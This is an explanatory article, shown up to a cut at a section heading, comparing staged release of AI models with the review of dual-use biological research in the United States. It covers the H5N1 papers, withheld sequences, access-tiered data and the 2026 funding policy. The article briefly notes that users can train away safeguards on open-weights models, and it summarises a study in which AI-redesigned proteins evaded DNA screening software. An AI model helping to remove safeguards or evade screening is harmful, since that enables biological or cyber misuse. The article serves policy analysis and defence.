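# Graduated release of AI models and the example of dual-use research review in the life sciences

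## Dual-use research and the choice to publish or withhold

Graduated release means making a risky finding or technology available in steps, or to some people before others, instead of making the usual choice between releasing it to everyone at once and withholding it. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now release their models this way. Biologists faced a comparable problem earlier. Since 2004, American scientists and officials have built, and several times rebuilt, a system for reviewing research that someone could misuse, largely because the choice between publishing a result and withholding it came too late to be of much use.

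### The terms

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or products could also be used to cause harm. The term's older meaning, from arms control and export law, is civilian technology with military applications, but biologists use it for any work that could help an attacker as well as a patient. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) gives vaccines as an example, because many of the methods virologists use to weaken a live virus for a vaccine also have offensive applications. In AI, a language model that can write and repair code for a programmer can also help an intruder write code for an attack. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) lists this misuse alongside fraud and disinformation.

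Defined that loosely, the term covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis note that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet no one holds the manufacturers responsible. They suggest keeping the label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. From 2012 to 2026, US policy similarly used a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life-science work whose misuse could do serious harm with little further modification. The definition in the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2012) depends heavily on the word "directly", since the knowledge or product must be something that a person could directly misapply.

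The term "gain-of-function research" has caused more confusion. In the broad sense set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes are common in nature, and biologists routinely induce them to learn what a gene does. The phrase entered public debate in 2011 with two federally funded studies of H5N1 bird flu, and there it came to mean experiments that make a dangerous pathogen more dangerous. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes it as now a catchall term, made politically loaded by the dispute over the origins of COVID-19. "Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research" is the official name for the part that the government will no longer fund.

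An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Locks and registers can protect stored samples, but they cannot prevent the misuse of a published method. The National Research Council's committee found that the rules of its day protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms but did not address the misuse of knowledge. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now names information hazards among the harms that reviewers should consider. The difficulty is that the same information often helps people working on a defence.

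### What a developer can release

Biologists mostly release their results as manuscripts, but AI developers have more options. A model consists of a program and its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. The developer can publish a paper with as much detail about data and method as it chooses, without releasing the model itself. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Or it can post the weights for download, creating an open-weights model that anyone can run, study and retrain on their own machines.

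Most of the options between withholding a model and releasing it fully involve access through the developer's servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can admit vetted customers first and the public later, cap the number of requests, block answers on some subjects and keep records. It can loosen one restriction at a time and watch the effects. If something goes wrong, it can close an account or take the model down.

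A journal editor can cut a methods section, delay a paper or try to limit its readers, but she cannot take back a copy once someone has it, and she will not learn what they do with it. A developer who releases open weights faces the same limits. Open weights may be harder to manage than papers, because a downloaded model works immediately, whereas a paper's reader still has to repeat the experiment. Users can also train away the developer's safeguards.

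A model kept on its developer's servers can also be partly copied. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention Alpaca, a small model from 2023 that its makers at Stanford described as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce". The Stanford group trained it on some 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, obtained through its ordinary interface. Alpaca imitated some of that model's behaviour fairly well, even though OpenAI had kept the weights private.

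### Papers that arrived finished

The American debate began with research papers. In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published work by Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile and found that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. In 2002 *Science* published a report by Eckard Wimmer's group, which had assembled infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised pieces of DNA.

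The mousepox authors had asked colleagues whether they should submit the paper. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and when others raised concerns after publication, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it. After the poliovirus paper was published, Representative Dave Weldon introduced a resolution in Congress that criticised the publication and called on journals to show restraint, but it did not pass.

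The National Research Council's committee reviewed both cases and defended publication in each. Its argument is strong on technique, since other papers had described the methods long before. It is weaker on the mousepox result. The committee conceded that the deaths of vaccinated mice were somewhat surprising and of potential concern, but argued that biologists could have predicted the effect and needed the warning to prepare for it.

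The argument over publication started after the experiments were finished. The laboratory already knew the result, and other biologists probably did too, because they talk to one another and present preliminary findings at meetings. An editor still had to decide whether to print the paper. In February 2003 the Journal Editors and Authors Group, a group of editors and scientists that included the editors of *Nature* and *PNAS*, set out its position in the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Where the harm of publication seemed to outweigh the benefit, the group wrote, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". Modification gave editors a third option, but the group acknowledged that findings also spread through seminars, meetings and electronic posting, which journal editors don't control.

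A July report by the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed several other proposals for Congress. Scientists could regulate themselves by consensus, as they had begun to do at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they discussed the safety of moving DNA between species. Publishers could screen articles. Federal funding agencies could require review, either before publication or before funding the work.

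### From the Fink report to the policy of July 2026

The National Research Council's study is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. Its main contribution was to call for judging a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began, which the committee found no body anywhere had the authority or the duty to do. The report named seven classes of "experiments of concern" that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carried them out or, failing that, published them in full.

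The committee chose existing local biosafety committees for the first tier of review. Institutions had to run these committees under guidelines on gene-splicing that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had issued after Asilomar. About 400 had registered with NIH. Under the plan, a researcher would state on the local committee's usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local committee would weigh benefit against danger and either clear the project or send it to an enlarged advisory committee at NIH, from which it might go to the director.

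The National Research Council left decisions about manuscripts to the journals. Its committee feared that a vague official category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology would scare scientists away from research on defences, and it judged this a greater risk than the occasional dangerous paper. It also called for a standing board of scientists and security experts to keep the list of experiments up to date and advise on hard cases. The mousepox work had been done in Australia, and the committee warned that an American system would not protect anyone for long unless other countries adopted something similar.

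The government set up the board first. It did not tell its agencies to search their projects for DURC until March 2012, eight years after the report and a few months into the dispute over the H5N1 papers. ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office, gives the sequence from 2012 to 2024. The last two steps in the table come from an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), and the policy that followed it.

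| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fink report | A proposal to review seven classes of experiment before the work begins |
| 2004 | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) | A standing panel of scientists and security experts, which later helped to fix the term DURC |
| March 2012 | Federal DURC policy | A duty on funding agencies to look for DURC in current and proposed projects and to draw up risk mitigation plans |
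| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | Special review before funding, for one kind of bird flu experiment |
| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | A matching duty on universities and other research institutions |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | A halt to money for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS while the NSABB deliberated |
| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens (P3CO) | Review before funding for a wider range of pathogens; the health department lifted its pause |
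| May 2024 | Two-category policy | One system for DURC (Category 1) and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (Category 2), with an extra layer of review for the second |
| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | A suspension of funding for DGOF research and an order to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days |
| 20 July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | A ban on federal funding for DGOF research, and independent review of projects that might turn into it |

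Most of these steps moved review earlier, from the finished manuscript to the grant proposal, and brought in more reviewers. They also widened the range of responses. Under the 2012 policy, an agency could ask researchers to change the design of an experiment, tighten security, or agree on how and when to communicate their results. It turned to voluntary redaction, classification or a refusal of funds only if such measures fell short.

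The July 2026 policy partly breaks with this pattern. It keeps a graded track for "potential" DGOF research, which can go ahead after review if reviewers are satisfied that it will not become DGOF research. The U.S. government says that DGOF research itself "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and no safeguards can make it eligible for a federal grant. A footnote to the definition says to weigh any contribution to vaccines or drugs against the possible harm, so benefits still help determine whether research counts as DGOF, but they can no longer justify allowing DGOF research.

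The government had already stopped funding twice before the ban, in 2014 and 2025. Counting the ban, the shift from yes-or-no decisions towards finer grades has reversed three times in twelve years.

The second stop also left a long gap. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) had an effective date of 6 May 2025, and the executive order was issued the day before. Two days after the order, NIH said in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would take no new applications for DGOF research. That summer, the Congressional Research Service could not say whether the older policies still governed the work that the 2024 policy would have covered. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential DGOF research as paused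 until the agency had set its own requirements.

The American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself, saying the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, quoted the society's statement in July 2026 in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

### The stages of a review

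The 2026 policy requires the lead scientist of a project that may count as potential DGOF research to compare the proposal with the policy's definitions and attest to the result in writing. If the project may fall under them, the scientist and a committee of at least five members at the scientist's institution write an initial comparison of risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they then write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which sets out the safeguards the project must follow. An independent board reviews both documents and makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable. Once the project is funded, the institution checks at least yearly that the scientist is following the plan. A breach can lead to loss of the grant and up to five years of ineligibility for others.

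AI developers have rough counterparts for several of these stages. A capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or restrict release, partly serves the purpose of the policy's definitions. A company's own safety staff roughly correspond to the institution's committee, and outside testers to the board. The system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, partly corresponds to the written assessment.

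The policy is least strict about publication, the stage at which the mousepox and poliovirus disputes broke out. A mitigation plan may require authors to warn a journal before they submit a paper. The policy's only request to journals is that they consider setting up their own review procedures.

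## Publishing part of a result, or only to some readers

Conditional publication means publishing a result with parts removed, after a delay, or only to approved readers. The journal editors' statement of 2003 had allowed for removing parts. In late 2011 the US government tried to go further by having journals leave the sensitive details out of two papers on bird flu and having approved scientists receive them privately. The plan failed within about four months. Two later, smaller attempts have worked better.

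### Two finished papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's March 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could change enough to pass easily from person to person. An institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to find out. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin worked separately and used different methods. Each produced a version of the virus that travelled through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. NIH learned that the results were dual-use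 only when the groups submitted their papers.

Federal officials asked the NSABB for advice, but the board had no legal authority over either journal, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither paper be published in full. It advised the journals to print the general conclusions, leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, and add an account of the research's purpose and safety precautions. The board's main concern was deliberate misuse. It also worried about accidents in laboratories that might copy the experiments, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review article, describes that concern as secondary, at least at first.

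Some people, such as health officials looking for dangerous changes in the viruses circulating among birds, had good reason to want the missing details. The board therefore asked the government to find a way to give them the full text, and the health department agreed to try. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, said that people with appropriate credentials and a legitimate purpose would get the information. Both research groups reluctantly accepted the cuts. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which they later extended to a year.

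### Why nobody built the channel

When the board met again at the end of March, officials told its members that the sharing system would not happen. In GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the explanation he had heard was "various legal and security impediments".

Export law was one of them, because American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Basic research is exempt only while the researchers share it freely, so by agreeing to withhold details the two groups had brought their papers under export control. Before the board's foreign experts could read the revised manuscripts, the American and Dutch governments both had to grant licences, and the experts saw only paper copies, which they had to return. According to the Congressional Research Service, sharing controlled information with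 a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory also counts as an export.

Not everyone regards this as a defect. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that needing a licence is different from being refused one. In her view, licensing is an orderly, legal way to decide who should see the rare finding that is too risky to publish. It would not control all sharing, though. Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, told the same committee that export rules don't cover exchanges between US citizens inside the United States, and that researchers can often avoid the rules by publishing. The committee's report, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), records their warning that stricter rules might push scientists to publish in order to avoid them.

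Public records law made it awkward for a federal agency to run the scheme. Any full manuscripts the agency kept would have been federal records, which anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act, and the act's national security exemption covers only classified documents. Classifying the manuscripts was hardly practical either, because the work had taken place in open laboratories, one of them Dutch, and many of the people who most needed the details were foreign health officials. Under a 1985 presidential directive that is still the basis of American policy, fundamental research is either published freely or classified, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) puts it.

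Publishing the details only to some readers meant that somebody had to choose them. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later set out the practical questions for the National Academies committee. He asked who would hold the data, what criteria a person would have to meet, who would decide, how the information would reach the people chosen, and how it would stay confidential once it had gone to a university or a public health laboratory. The Congressional Research Service raised similar points, and also asked what penalty would stop a reader from passing the details on. It thought the government could solve these problems if it spent enough, since the government already vets scientists who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens. But Ken Berns, another member of the board, said of the job in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that "no agency was willing to take it on".

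The scheme also had a diplomatic drawback. Under a framework agreed in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of the research. Some countries might have seen restricted access to the results as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples.

### The second vote

At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors presented unpublished data there and clarified several points about their experiments. They then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the NSABB to review them again.

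The board met on 29 and 30 March. It read the new versions, questioned the authors, and heard unpublished field data and a classified security briefing. Its members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. The vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6 in favour, on condition that he first made some scientific clarifications.

The majority gave its reasons in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. Withholding the data could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on.

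The minority disagreed about the facts. Fouchier's altered virus seemed to them as dangerous as its natural parent, so they considered his paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because health services could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time, and focusing on the laboratory's mutations might distract those services from other mutations in nature. One dissenting member later wrote to NIH that the review process had been flawed.

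The official findings omit part of the reason for the vote. Imperiale said that once the sharing system was gone, the choice was between printing everything and printing nothing, and that this was a big reason full publication seemed important the second time. Berns said much the same. So the vote can't be read simply as a judgment that the cuts had been unnecessary. In the findings, both the majority and the minority called for a way to share sensitive results with those who needed them. The board urged the government to develop one quickly, and expected papers that would need it "in the very near future".

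*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) announced on 19 April that the government agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after he obtained a Dutch export licence.

### Cuts at the end of a project

The board could control little by the time it first read the papers. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors and advisers on two continents had copies of the manuscripts. Asking for cuts then mainly changed the legal status of the research and created a need for a distribution system that would have taken far longer to build than two journals could reasonably wait. The board concluded, as the Fink report had, that review should start early in the research, not after the experiments, "let alone when a manuscript is ready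 for publication".

The delay did have some value. The first recommendation was based on manuscripts that left important points unclear, and the researchers' clarifications in Geneva changed how most of the board saw the danger. If the journals had printed the original versions in the autumn, the public argument would have started from a less clear description of the viruses. Holding a paper for a few months while experts question the researchers is a modest form of conditional publication, and it doesn't require a list of approved readers.

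The affair led *Nature*'s editors to decide in 2012, as a general policy, not to cut key findings or send them only to selected readers. The journal had commissioned its own assessment of risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Campbell argued that a paper without its key methods or data can't get proper peer review and that nobody can build on it. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system that would give the details to people with a need to know, but no government has built one for research papers.

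The dispute was also unusual, since Harris counted only six manuscripts that the government referred to the NSABB between its creation in 2004 and mid-2016. Two of the others, from 2005, were about the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, and the board recommended publishing both with more discussion of the benefits to public health. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) reviews the best-known disputes over dangerous papers, including those on the 1918 virus, H5N1 and horsepox synthesis, and finds that all ended in publication.

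### A toxin sequence held back until a treatment existed

In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a result only in part, which *Science* and *Nature* had not managed to do. Scientists at the California Department of Public Health had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick infant. Early tests suggested that existing antitoxins did not work against it. The journal published two papers on the discovery, and the scientists agreed to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence.

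Doctors could learn from the papers that the toxin existed and how it had behaved in the patient without needing the sequence. After consulting several federal agencies, the researchers held the missing data themselves, so no journal or government office had to run an access scheme. Outsiders had no public procedure for requesting the data. The researchers would publish the sequence once an effective antitoxin was available, so release depended on the danger rather than on who wanted access.

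The restriction, imposed because no treatment was thought to exist, lasted a little over a year. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the bacterium's genome in late 2014. In 2015 a group led by Susan Maslanka, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that it was completely neutralised by an antitoxin already in medical use when the restriction began.

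That is an argument for tying a restriction to a stated condition, since people can test whether the condition has been met. It also shows a drawback of restricting access, because other laboratories were the ones likely to correct the mistake and they needed material from the discoverers to do so. If the discoverers had withheld both the sequence and the bacterium, the belief that no treatment worked might have lasted much longer.

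Harris knew of only two other cases in which editors had acted on such concerns. In each, the editors rejected a manuscript because they and its author could not agree on what to cut. One of the two authors published the paper elsewhere.

### Data in the hands of a third party

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a paper in October 2025 under an arrangement closer to the one the NSABB had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order commonly use software to check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) tested whether artificial intelligence could defeat that check. Working entirely on the computer, the group used AI design tools to rewrite known harmful proteins so that the sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Several screening programs missed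 many of the rewritten versions. The group told the programs' makers and government officials before the public, and the makers issued updates. On average, the updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

*Science* published the paper's argument and overall results openly. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an author of the paper, explained the terms in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). Applicants give IBBIS their name, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist and whether the work is relevant. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from fairly harmless summaries, through technical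 data, to the software itself. Successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The restriction has no fixed end date, but the terms allow IBBIS to lift it when appropriate, and to pass the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS has to close.

Most of Campbell's questions have an answer here. IBBIS holds the data, a named body decides who gets it, and the criteria are public at least in outline. Campbell's last question was about keeping information secret once a university has it. That depends on a signed agreement, and it is hard to see an alternative. This team had several advantages over the flu researchers. They had set out to study a security problem, so they knew from the start that some of their results would be sensitive, and they could settle the terms with the journal before publication. IBBIS, as a private organisation abroad, is not subject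 to the Freedom of Information Act. The software makers, whose need was most urgent, already had what they needed.

Anyone who wants to check the 97% figure against the original designs has to ask IBBIS first, so a committee outside the journal now controls part of how a scientific claim is checked. That may be acceptable for one paper in which only a small part is dangerous, but it would burden a whole field more. Researchers have proposed similar access tiers for biological AI models and their training data.

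### What journals catch

Most papers are never considered for a scheme like this. An author or editor must first notice the problem, and the surveys suggest that for a long time editors were poorly placed to do so.

| Survey | Journals or editors | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' survey of 2011, cited by Harris | 127 editors, serving some 292 life-science journals | 11 had experience of a biosecurity review; 11 said their journal had a written policy |
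| Survey reported in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) | 155 journals | 7.7% had a policy; 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper |
| Comparison by Hurst and Bobier (2025) | Leading life-science and AI journals | About half of the life-science journals had a relevant policy, against 22% of the AI journals |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Hurst and Bobier looked at leading journals and the earlier surveys covered a wider range. That difference may account for some of the apparent progress, but it doesn't as easily explain the gap between the two fields in 2025.

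In the 2011 survey, nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third thought that national security might sometimes require a form of censorship. But nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one.

Editors rarely block a paper over dual-use risk, even when they check for it. Campbell said that *Nature* sent six papers for a technical assessment of dual-use risk in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none of them for that reason. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors have almost always published worrying papers on pathogens in full, usually after asking for more information about safety precautions and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value.

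Harris thought these numbers were low because manuscripts posing a serious risk really were rare, and she expected them to remain so. But she also gave reasons to suspect that editors were missing dangerous papers, which would keep the numbers low too. British researchers who held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 found that very few of them had thought about how others might misuse their work. Imperiale told the National Academies that neither reviewers nor editors have the training to recognise DURC, and that it is unfair to ask journals to screen for it. He wanted funding agencies to identify such projects at the start.

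Harris also saw a conflict of interest at each step, which leaves everyone involved with little to gain by raising concerns. Researchers want to publish, their colleagues on review committees may fear retaliation, and editors tend to see restrictions as an attack on the sharing of results.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, further reduce journals' control over what becomes public. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), by Smith and Sandbrink, cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting papers. Smith and Sandbrink also examined three large servers, bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv, and found that all three screened submissions, but for different things. If a server posts a paper containing a dangerous method, a journal that later spots the danger can refuse to publish the paper, but the method is already public.

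Software may help with the volume of papers. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a word filter and then a language model to search 52,000 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for work that might count as DURC. They describe this as the first systematic analysis of such content on open preprint servers, which means the debate over publication had gone on for two decades without a count of what scientists were posting. The results of such a search need careful handling, because a list of the most worrying papers would itself be an information hazard.

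WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* records that WHO met editors, representatives of major publishers and a preprint publisher in September 2025 to discuss their methods, including author declarations.

### RAND's disclosure framework

Some organisations produce hazardous information without handling pathogens, and their work falls outside most official rules. The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research institute RAND, studies topics such as AI in biology. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the centre should decide what to publish.

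The process begins while a team is still writing its proposal, when the lead researcher fills in a short form that usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to produce information that could cause harm. If the answer is no, and the managers agree, the form ends there. Otherwise the researcher describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, how the team plans to share its findings, and what good the information could do. A second form, with 16 questions, is due within eight weeks of the start of the project and no later than its midpoint, when the team should have a better idea of what it will find. At the end of the project, before publication, the team goes through both forms again, and reviewers compare the answers with the earlier ones to catch hazards that nobody had expected.

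On the second form, the researcher answers several questions about the likelihood of harm with scores from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), using a scale adapted from one that American intelligence agencies use. The researcher also scores the consequences, from negligible to catastrophic. The average scores for likelihood and consequences place the project on a five-by-five grid, and its position suggests one of four outcomes.

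| Risk group | Recommended outcome |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on, with no restriction |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without the hazardous parts, such as the method or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, release nothing publicly, and share results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For instance, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group. The grid alone doesn't determine the decision, because the centre's leaders also read the written answers and weigh the benefits. In difficult cases they can call in a panel of experts, but the centre still makes the decision.

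Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can put a chance of one in a hundred and a chance of one in ten thousand in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This error matters most for very unlikely but terrible events, the kind that most worry biosecurity specialists. For these events, Atanda and colleagues recommend careful judgment and, where possible, a direct calculation.

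The framework would correct the timing problem of 2011 by having researchers, managers and reviewers discuss what to publish at least three times, starting before anyone has a result to defend. It does less about the lack of a channel for restricted sharing. The "high" outcome assumes that an organisation can share a finding with only a few people, but the framework leaves open how feasible this is. One expert the team consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even when only people who need it are supposed to see it. The early exit also relies on a researcher recognising a hazard, and the surveys of scientists give little reason to be confident that researchers will.

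### What the 2026 policy asks of authors and editors

Under the July 2026 policy, the risk mitigation plan for a potential DGOF project can include rules on sharing information, so a funder and a laboratory could agree before the first experiment on what to leave out.

The U.S. government requires much less at the manuscript stage. The policy's section on publication requires disclosure from authors only if a journal tells them to identify such research in their cover letters. They must then describe the precautions they took, any steps to limit information risks that the funder required, and how far their institution's review has progressed. Editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review for papers on potential DGOF research. In Hurst and Bobier's comparison, roughly half of even the leading life-science journals lacked a relevant policy, so many editors may never receive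 the information that authors are ready to supply.

The policy does not change the export rules. Research still loses its exemption from them if the government makes a security review of the manuscript a condition of funding, as the Congressional Research Service explained in 2013. Some universities refuse grants with such conditions. An agency that wants to use the new plans to restrict publication will have to deal with these problems in advance, or the trouble of 2012 will recur at an earlier stage.

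### Restricted results in cryptography

AI companies now have to decide how much of their own research to publish, and to whom. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. The companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

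Anthropic had published other results a few days before, on 30 November, in four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack did not break the American standards based on those methods, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency said this work was separate from the unpublished discoveries, which concern cryptography now in use. When a system that people already rely on has a weakness, there is a strong case for first telling those who can repair it, much as Wittmann's group told the makers of screening software.

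The companies hold the restricted findings themselves, as the California scientists held their sequence, but the government has wanted a larger say in the decision. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause.

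The request, like the flu dispute, involved both restricting a result and stopping the research behind it. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weakness, a pause mainly delays the people who would have built the replacement.

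The history of H5N1 supports her premise, since two groups on different continents had reached similar results by different methods at almost the same time. It also suggests that secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. The delay is useful only if people use it to make repairs. That same week, American officials were urging organisations to move faster to newer forms of encryption.

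## What brings a project or a model under review

Early review depends on somebody noticing, while a project is still a proposal, that it needs review. Most biology doesn't, so the rules have to pick out the few projects that do. They can fail by missing dangerous projects or by catching harmless ones. American policy relied on a list of organisms in 2012, on two tiers of research in 2024 and on a description of bad outcomes in 2026. AI developers mostly decide whether a model needs review by looking at what it can do.

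### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Under the 2012 policy, a project came up for review if it met two conditions. It had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the deadlier strains of bird flu. It also had to be likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful, helping it spread or resist treatment, or widening the range of species it could infect. Officials then judged whether the project met the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC).

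The list made the first step easy, because a scientist can check 15 names in a minute and two scientists will get the same answer. Pannu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, accept that lists draw clear lines and would keep them for controlling who may hold or export a whole organism. But they think lists work badly as a test of which research needs review.

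A list of agents can leave out dangerous ones. The mousepox virus was not among the 15 on the list, although the mousepox paper had helped to start the debate. The coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were also missing, so pausing funding for gain-of-function work on them took a separate decision in October 2014. Biologists also increasingly use parts of one organism to give another a new trait, and the result can be hard to match to an entry on a list. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel, chaired by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, that urged officials to look instead at the properties that make a pathogen dangerous and at how new technology could change them. The panel also warned that people who trust a list may become complacent about dangers that aren't on it.

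Officials nevertheless continued to base their rules on named organisms after the H5N1 dispute. *Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell, February 2013) reported two new sets of rules for scientists working with certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

### Two tiers in 2024

The 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens targeted viruses with a high fatality rate, a criterion that also proved too narrow. The virus behind COVID-19 kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spreads so easily that it caused devastation worldwide. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the NSABB had therefore proposed also reviewing work on less deadly pathogens. The board was also discussing software, such as programs that could be used to work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

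The policy of May 2024 sorted research by the agent involved and the expected outcome. Category 1 kept the name DURC and covered nine outcomes, similar to the old seven. The American magazine The Dispatch reported that the list of agents had grown. Category 2 was for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It covered research that could make such a pathogen spread more easily among people, make them sicker or help it evade their immunity, and research that would recreate or transfer an eradicated or enhanced pathogen. It applied regardless of which pathogen the scientists started from. An experiment on transmissibility could therefore fall into either category, depending on what the altered organism might do to the human population.

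The new rules would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), an excerpt from *Science*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the previous guidance. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins who worries more about impeding useful work, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. There was little chance to test the tiers on real projects before the executive order of May 2025 overtook the policy.

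### Outcomes without a list

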